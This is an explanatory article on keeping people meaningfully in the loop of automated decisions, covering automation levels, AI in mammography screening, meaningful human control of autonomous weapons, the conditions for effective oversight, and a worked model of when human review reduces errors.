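# How people can stay meaningfully in the loop of automated decisions and keep their understanding

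## Where people stand in an automated decision

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated decision takes effect. Banks use software to score loan applicants, judges consult programs that estimate the risk of reoffending, and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze medical scans. Institutions that use these systems often promise to keep a person in the loop, and European legislators have written versions of this promise into law. Research on whether people can keep this promise is older than current AI. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in aircraft, power plants and remotely operated machines, where designers gave the routine work to a computer and left the rest to the operator.

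The phrase "in the loop" comes from control engineering. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's early work on remotely operated machines. Sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and designers can extend this loop so that it passes through a human supervisor. In everyday speech, though, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything. Wilson and colleagues argue that the two senses have become confused, so a phrase that suggests control may describe a person who only receives information. "Humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", is their word for using such labels to make a system look safe. They would stop using the metaphor for most decision systems now in use. Other researchers have kept it and tried to define it by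 specifying what the person does and when.

### Four stages of a decision

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, on a ten-step scale from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without any human input. Two "partly automated" systems may therefore have little in common. One may collect and sort the information and leave the choice to a person, while another carries out a choice that a person made unaided.

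Breast cancer screening in Germany shows how the stages divide in practice. Radiographers take four X-ray images of each woman, and two radiologists read them independently. If either sees something suspicious, the two meet with a head radiologist and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could add AI to this routine. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, scored every scan and tagged those it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist. Scans it rated highly suspicious had a "safety net". The radiologist read the scan first, and if they found nothing, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

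Here people still gather the information with an X-ray machine. The software does much of the analysis and suggests decisions, and the clinic's staff act on the result. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison was not randomised. Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer.

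### In, on and out of the loop

At the fifth level of the automation scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth, it carries out the suggestion unless the person objects within a limited time. So if the person has left the room, the computer does nothing at level five but still acts at level six.

Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, which makes them a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch. A compulsory signature puts the signer in the loop, however routine the signing has become. A supervisor who watches and lets a decision pass is on the loop, and their watching can still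 matter because they would have stopped a bad decision.

People on the loop also differ in when they can correct the system. Some watch in real time and can stop the decision in front of them. Others review logs or weekly audits, so their corrections change only later decisions. A person can also set limits in advance and revise them based on how the system behaves. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. For the braking, they can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand. So it makes more sense to ask whether someone is in the loop for a particular decision than for the car as a whole.

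Baum and Laux do not define a third position, but their scheme leaves room for one. A person is out of the loop of a decision if it takes effect without them and they have no chance to correct it first. Someone who audits a system every Friday is out of the loop of Tuesday's decisions and on the loop of the process as a whole. (Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing. That is a state of mind, and it can afflict a person whose approval every decision requires.)

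A radiologist can occupy any of these positions. In the German study, radiologists were in the loop because no result went out until they had read the scan. They would be on the loop if the software issued each day's results at six o'clock unless a radiologist watching the list held one back.

The remaining position, out of the loop, became legally possible in September 2026, when Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. All other scans still go to at least one radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, and national guidelines will determine whether any screening programme adopts the method. For a woman whose scan the software clears, every radiologist is out of the loop. Vara says a monitoring system keeps people on the loop of the screening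 as a whole by tracking detection and recall rates at each site and returning the site to full human reading if the rates go outside set limits. As Vara describes it, this fallback is automatic, so whether anyone is on the loop depends on who sets the limits and who looks at the figures.

The German study tested AI as an aid to radiologists, as The Next Web points out, not as a replacement for them on scans tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues did calculate that if nobody had read those scans, which were 57% of the total, the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI, and the clinics would have recalled fewer women. However, 20 women in the AI group had cancers that were found because a radiologist disagreed with the "normal" tag, out of 1,679 cancers in the group. A screening programme has to weigh those 20 cases against the hours that radiologists spend on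 the other tagged scans.

Reading scans and overseeing the software that reads them are separate jobs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologists who review its flags do the diagnostic task. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the software's performance is drifting. Human oversight, in this sense, is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm from it. Baum and Laux class it as an on-the-loop role. In small clinics, one radiologist may have to do both jobs and so oversee a process they are part of.

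### Who arranges the choice

A person can be in the loop for every decision and still have little influence on the outcome. Tony Bader, a company executive, describes this problem in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). A recruiter approves a shortlist, or a credit officer signs off on a risk score, after software has already ranked the candidates, selected the evidence and set a default. The signature identifies who was accountable, but not who shaped the decision. Bader offers no measurements to support his argument, but the four stages help explain the problem. The person acts at the third stage, after the software has determined in the first two what they will look at.

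In the German screening study, radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before they opened a scan. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on scans with no classification. Clear scans are probably quicker to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues could not time radiologists who worked without the AI, so the difference may not mean that the tag made radiologists hurry. The safety net showed its alerts only after radiologists had read the scan themselves. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, a little under half, and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. These radiologists were evidently not approving whatever the software suggested, though the figures do not show how many of the rejections were right.

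Software can also determine how much human attention a case gets. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme, in which software sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one. A radiologist who read a scan alone still made the final decision on it, but no second radiologist checked it because the software had assigned it to only one.

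### Causing, answering for and understanding an outcome

Being "meaningfully in the loop" can mean at least three things: that a person helps cause the outcome, is responsible for it, or understands it. People who use the phrase seldom say which they mean, and one can be true of a person without the others.

The operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted down in 1979, had a large effect on the accident but understood little of what was happening. They shut off pumps that had started automatically and would have helped cool the core, because they believed too much water was flowing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish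 accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but also points to the designers of the control room and to managers who had put off repairs. The paper uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

An auditor can understand a decision without having caused it. A radiologist who reviews last month's automatically cleared scans may find a tumour and see exactly why the software missed it. The radiologist had no part in the result the patient received, and nobody could reasonably blame them for it.

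Responsibility is harder to separate from the other two. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual philosophical account, in which a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. But institutions can assign responsibility to someone who meets neither condition. The head of a screening unit, for example, may have to answer for a tumour missed on a scan they never saw, because the post carries that duty. This can be sensible if the head also has the power to change how the unit works. Without that power, the head has the kind of oversight role that Gaube and colleagues warn against, with responsibility for harm but no ability to prevent it. Theories of meaningful human control are attempts to define when it is fair to assign responsibility in this way.

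People's sense of responsibility is an uncertain guide to how much control they had. Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and depending on the participant's group, software left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, people with a single option made the fewest mistakes. In the tenth, every available action led to a crash, because the experimenters wanted all groups to experience one. People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options, so a small choice seems to have been enough. However, the groups with a choice may have felt more responsible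 partly because they had made more mistakes earlier.

A person's place in the process also affects how outsiders judge them. In an experiment reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The error and the injury were the same in both cases, though jurors may have had a good reason to distinguish them, since a first reading without the AI is some evidence of care. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams (2026)* describes how people more generally shift responsibility towards the human when a human and an AI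 share it for a decision. An institution can thus have a person who feels responsible, and whom everyone regards as responsible, without having anyone who could have changed the outcome.

### Tools, agents and integrated technology

Where people stand also depends on the kind of technology they are dealing with. An external tool is a device or program that a person consults and can put aside. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools. Integrated technology is so closely tied to a person's thinking that they use it without consulting it as a separate source.

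The screening software is an external tool because a radiologist can close it and judge the same images. With an agent, the person's position may change from one step to the next. For example, someone who must approve each of an agent's payments is in the loop for the payments, but perhaps out of it for the search that selected the supplier.

Baum and Laux's example of integrated technology is a surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display that overlays the patient's body with structures hidden beneath the tissue. Their test is whether the person could have reached the same judgement independently. The radiologist could, at least in principle, but the surgeon could not, because the boundaries that guide the knife are visible only through the display. Baum and Laux treat this as a matter of degree, and one of their cases involves no special display. A doctor in intensive care works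 for a long time with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and gradually learns to see danger the way the software's models represent it. The doctor is on the loop and can override any alert, but the system they are supposed to check has shaped the judgement they would use to override it.

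## Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that a system responds to human reasons and that some person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners wanted a standard that required more than a person's presence at the controls. Philosophers later built a theory on the phrase, and engineers have applied it to self-driving cars and, more tentatively, to surgical robots.

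### The operator who presses a button

Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, introduced the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK government policy. Ministers had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor readings as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system properly assessed the laws of war. The paper argues that a person always sets the limits of a mission, so promising only "human control" rules out very little. It calls for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have enough information about the target area, the reasons the system suggested a target and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start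 the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

A person who has to start every attack is in the loop, but campaigners thought this requirement too weak on its own, because the person may have nothing to go on except the machine's signal. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, told diplomats that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015) made the same point about British policy. If an operator presses the button whenever a light goes on, the weapon cannot fire without them, but their involvement only delays each attack by a moment and does not change which targets are attacked.

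A person can rely on machines without becoming this operator. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and depends entirely on sensors and computers, but in their view still has meaningful control. They identify three components of such control: a conscious and informed decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a weapon and training that make effective control possible. The third component also involves people who are nowhere near the battlefield.

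The phrase spread partly because it was loose. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments could support it without banning all autonomous technology or agreeing on what "autonomy" means. *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, reports that most delegations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons came to stress human control. But they did not all mean the same thing by it. In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping Article 36's qualifier "over individual attacks", so the phrase could equally refer to control over a whole weapon system. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some supporters see meaningful human control as a way to make weapons comply with the existing laws of war, while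 others want it as an additional law, which could prohibit a weapon that obeyed all the existing ones.

Much of the case for an additional law rests on the responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp (2022) defines this as a situation in which responsibility is diminished because people have given up control to an autonomous system, and credits the idea to the philosophers Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007). Sparrow found good reasons against blaming the designers, the commanding officer or the machine when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Other philosophers deny that these gaps exist. Veluwenkamp replies that control would matter even if they were right, because it should lie with the person who ought to be responsible.

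### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to define the phrase precisely enough for designers to use. They start from the premise that the control that matters is the kind that makes a person morally responsible. Philosophers have long disagreed about what kind that is. Libertarians about free will hold that people are responsible only if their choices escape ordinary causes, and sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have rational control over them. Without trying to settle the debate, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a compatibilist theory because it does not treat every decision delegated to a machine as a loss of responsibility.

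The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 called the necessary control "guidance control". Its two conditions both concern the mechanism, or mental process, that leads a person to act.

The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that, in a broad enough range of situations, it would detect a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A person with agoraphobia may meet only the first part of this condition. They see that someone in the street needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but are unable to do so.

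The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the outcome, because they chose it as their method. A brainwashed person fails this condition because, although their behaviour may respond very well to reasons, those reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing.

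To apply their account to machines as well as people, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven must also assume that the mechanism behind a decision can extend beyond the brain. They draw on philosophers who regard tools and surroundings as parts of the mind. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone's software becomes part of the mechanism by which the commander acts, and the two conditions apply to the whole mechanism. Readers who reject this view of the mind can still treat the step as an analogy, but they then have more reason to ask how far a drone and its crew resemble a single agent.

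### Tracking and tracing

Tracking, the adapted form of responsiveness to reasons, requires a decision-making system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in its environment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowledge depends on what a person would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a military system reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact if it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they were not.

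A run of correct answers is therefore not enough to show that a system is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Meaningful control similarly requires that the system's behaviour would change if the commander's moral reasons changed.

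Tracing, the adapted form of ownership, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. With a complex system, responsibility may trace back beyond the operator to an engineer or an inspector.

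Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

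Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracking and tracing are necessary for control, but that control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it in their sense, and is guilty for that reason.

### Applying the two conditions

The operator who presses the button whenever a light goes on does not help the system track the right reasons, because they would press it even if the light came on for a school bus. The system might still track those reasons if the sensors and software behind the light did, but then the credit would belong to the designers. The operator also fails the tracing condition if they do not know what makes the light go on, and this ignorance does not always excuse them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems have a duty to check beforehand,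 or have someone check for them, whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have inspected the collision-avoidance system but did not may be to blame when it later leaves them unable to act. Designers have a matching duty to make the inspection possible.

A self-driving car has to track the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road. It does not have to track its owner's personal view of the speed limit, so a car that will not speed can still be under meaningful human control. Engineers can make tracking easier by changing the road. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be acceptable in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. In a 2016 crash that killed the driver, a car in autonomous mode failed to track a fact when it mistook a white truck for sky. The tracing condition depends on what the people involved knew. If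 a driver trusts the car to handle everything, while engineers who know better assume that the driver is watching, nobody satisfies this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want research on what drivers can actually do when a car hands back control, and training and licences based on the findings.

The third case is a weapon that no one supervises once it is in the air. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Commanders would then launch the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and would be at fault if they launched it anywhere else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control does not require someone to be there at the moment of attack, but they doubt that a procedure gives commanders the necessary understanding.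 Before a launch, a general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the laws of war in that place, the risk that an enemy could hijack its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also judged in 2018 that existing machines could not reliably distinguish a civilian from a civilian who has joined the fighting, and so failed at tracking as well.

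### Control without an operator

Many people would not call this third case control. The law scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The drunk driver example seems to support them, because no one would say that the driver had the car under control, even though tracing explains why the driver is responsible for the crash.

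Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by defining tracing so that it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, not just someone to blame afterwards. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) goes further by distinguishing "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a user has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which take over the deciding. On this account, a weapon can extend a commander's will even with nobody in the loop, and such a weapon is by its nature under meaningful control.

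The history of the phrase does not settle whether control must be direct. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that meaningful human control was always about processes and rules, and never about direct physical control of a weapon. That is hard to reconcile with Article 36's 2013 paper, which required a human operator to take a positive action to start each attack. However, the 2013 paper also recognises that one attack may include several targets, and it discusses anti-missile guns on ships, which fire automatically. Defenders of these guns say that operators keep control by understanding the sensors and limiting where and for how long the guns run.

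These limits suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. A person who is not involved in an individual shot can still control it through an earlier decision, but only while the facts behind that decision hold. A commander who switches on a ship's defences for ten minutes in open sea can foresee nearly everything the guns might hit, but one who sends a weapon to search a city for a week cannot. Article 36 sets its limit at the point where a weapon makes several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

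Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics (Heller, 2023). Real soldiers are biased, tired and afraid, and Heller expects machines to comply with the laws of war better than they do. This is a strong point about tracking, since a machine may respond to legally relevant facts more reliably than a frightened person. It does not resolve the question of tracing, because even a very reliable weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone must still be responsible for the decision to use it.

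### Whose reasons should the system track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the reasons must be human. They may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, and the theory leaves open the moral question of which ones are relevant. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci later arranged these reasons on a "proximity scale". For example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway and, further back, because the driver wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. The car should respond to all of these reasons.

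Veluwenkamp objects that plans and intentions are not reasons in the sense the theory needs. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move a person to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that Fischer and Ravizza must have meant normative reasons, because a drug addict responds to the desire for drugs but cannot respond to the facts that count against taking them. A system that tracked only its users' intentions could likewise carry out those intentions even when they were mistaken.

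This correction creates a new problem for assigning responsibility. Supporters of the theory also use tracking to identify who is responsible, because they hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are the ones in control of it. But some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a car brakes because braking prevents suffering, that is equally a reason for the engineer and the driver, so it cannot show which of them controls the car.

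Veluwenkamp thinks supporters could respond in three ways. They could reject moral theories of this kind, which would be a drawback because many people accept them. They could go back to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose. Veluwenkamp finds this last option the most plausible.

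The third option works well for the car, since tracing already identifies people by their role and knowledge. It works less well for the commander who orders an unlawful attack. In the original theory, the weapon is under control because it tracks the commander's bad reasons. If only normative reasons count, the weapon does not respond to the facts that weigh against the attack, so it seems not to be under meaningful control even though it does exactly what the guilty commander wants. Supporters of this option would have to say that a person can be fully responsible for a system that is not under meaningful human control.

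### Measuring control

A condition that nobody can test is of little use to an engineer. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews attempts to make these two conditions testable, including several of Calvert's own. The most advanced come from automated driving. One method, which Calvert and colleagues published in 2024, divides a driving system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, and estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, which gives a score for tracing. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini have proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets out what a human must do.

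A score makes it possible to compare two designs, but it can also hide important gaps. In the earlier example, the programmers might score well on average for knowledge and the commanders for accepting responsibility, even though nobody has both. A useful test would have to assess each person individually.

Engineers can test part of tracking by changing one fact and watching the output, for example by showing the classifier a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will pass every such test, so someone must decide how reliable a system has to be for a given purpose. Testing the response to reasons is harder because people first have to agree on which reasons matter, and although engineers can measure whether a car follows a list of norms, they can't measure whether the list is right.

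### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap arises when a system does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for harm they had little control over. A company where nobody satisfies the tracing condition can disguise its responsibility gap by putting a person beside the machine and blaming them when it fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that such blame is unfair and may not hold up in court, since criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise.

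The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues shows how a design choice can push an overseer towards much the same position as the operator with the light. Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the final, unavoidable crash. They had seven seconds to respond to each emergency, and until that last flight the action the software left them was always the right one.

Limiting people to two or four options did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them all six. Only limiting them to one option did, so designers in this experiment could not have gained safety without losing some of the overseer's sense of responsibility. People did not shift that responsibility to the developer, whom all the groups rated about equally responsible. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six options.

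Participants with one option could still formally refuse it, but across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that offering one should not satisfy an institution's legal duty of oversight. They also warn that a screen with one sensible option and one absurd option might keep people feeling responsible without giving them any real control. The participants were not trained overseers and nothing real was at stake, so professionals may react differently. Their answers also concern feelings, which are only part of tracing. An overseer who feels responsible but does not understand the system is still unprepared to prevent harm and can easily be blamed for it.

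### Weapons policy in late 2026

No treaty specifically requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text.

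Support for binding rules is nevertheless broad. By the campaign's own count, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the number of states in favour is about three quarters of the number that have ratified the convention. During the talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still used the campaigners' phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Even if every state agreed to do so, they would still have to decide whether that means a person approving each attack or a commander setting the limits in advance.

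In the United States, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon are in dispute over who may set such conditions. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel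 designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Tracking and tracing cannot settle this dispute, because the theory allows a system to track the reasons of either the developer, which may know best where its model fails, or the government, which has to answer to voters for how its army fights.

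## What an effective overseer needs

Under the theory of meaningful human control, someone must understand a system well enough to prevent harm. In hospitals, banks and public offices, this person is often an overseer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Researchers have tried to define "effectively", some by listing what the overseer must know and be able to do. Effectiveness can also be measured by counting the errors that remain after a review, and even a conscientious reviewer can increase the number of errors.

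### Layers and aims of oversight

Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as a deliberate activity. A radiologist who happens to notice an odd result becomes an overseer only when the hospital assigns them the task and gives them the training and time to do it. Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so even a careful review is ineffective if it never changes an outcome.

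Oversight can be divided into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person handles individual outputs, such as when a radiologist corrects the software's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer compares results across many cases and retrains the software if its accuracy drifts. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and may order retraining based on what patients report.

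People in one layer can see problems that people in another cannot. A radiologist cannot tell from a single scan whether the software misses more bleeds in women than in men, and a developer who studies monthly totals cannot help the patient being scanned. The radiologist therefore needs a way to report recurring errors to someone who can change the software. But adding people does not always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

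Oversight can also have more or less demanding aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the software fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A radiologist who takes over during a system failure has to know what the software had already done and still be able to read scans unaided. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice a wrong output while the software appears to be working normally, then decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is synergy, in which the overseer corrects wrong outputs and keeps right ones reliably enough that the two together do better than either would alone.

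A person and an AI can make fewer errors together than either makes alone. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) compared diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and the two together made 7. However, the study excluded scans on which three senior radiologists could not settle the diagnosis, so it left out some of the cases a reviewer would have found hardest.

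### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if they have all four of the following: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out).

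Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if nobody acts on the overseer's decisions. Even a radiologist who sees at once that the software has missed a bleed lacks causal power if the hospital's computers have already sent the result to the ward and the radiologist cannot recall it or reach the doctor in charge.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. A radiologist with full authority to override would lack this access if the screen showed the software's "normal" tag without the scan, or if nobody had told them that the software often fails on images from an older machine.

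Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and follow through. A radiologist who has the images, the authority and the best intentions may still stop taking in what they see after hours of clear scans. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. They count a reflex such as hitting the stop button when a factory robot is about to injure someone as self-controlled.

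A radiologist who is rested, well informed and has the power to override the system may still approve its results without proper scrutiny because the hospital pays by the scan. Such a radiologist lacks fitting intentions. This failure can be deliberate, as when a racist overseer of a university admissions system overrides high rankings for applicants of colour, but ordinary working conditions can also cause it. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to justify their decisions may be more attentive, but may also avoid overriding the system if each override means filing a report.

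On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. A hospital that blamed a reviewer who could not change any results would be using them as a moral crumple zone. The racist admissions overseer is fully responsible but still ineffective because they lack fitting intentions, much like the commander who has meaningful control over a weapon and knowingly orders an unlawful attack.

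The conditions also affect one another. An overseer under severe time pressure may not have time to understand a warning or, in extreme cases, to press the button. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI graded badly. To do this they needed to know how the AI reached its grades, so better information could also have made the work more tolerable and the overseers more willing to do it well.

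Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have "sufficient" power and knowledge. They deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different jobs require different amounts. For simple decisions, we can calculate a minimum.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system answers yes or no and a reviewer can reverse any answer. Let e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

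e − e·d + (1 − e)·f

so review reduces errors only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f.

If a system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of those errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 correct answers removes 30 errors but adds about 47, so the total rises from 50 to about 67.

This reviewer catches most of the errors and leaves 95% of the correct answers alone, but still does harm. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces many errors. To break even, the reviewer could wrongly override at most about 3.2% of correct answers. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, or one correct answer in 165. The table shows the same reviewer working with three systems, with figures per 1,000 cases rounded down.

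| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47 | 67 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49 | 53 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who greatly improves a mediocre system can make an excellent one worse. As a system becomes more accurate, its reviewers have to be more careful about overriding it, but they also have fewer errors to learn from.

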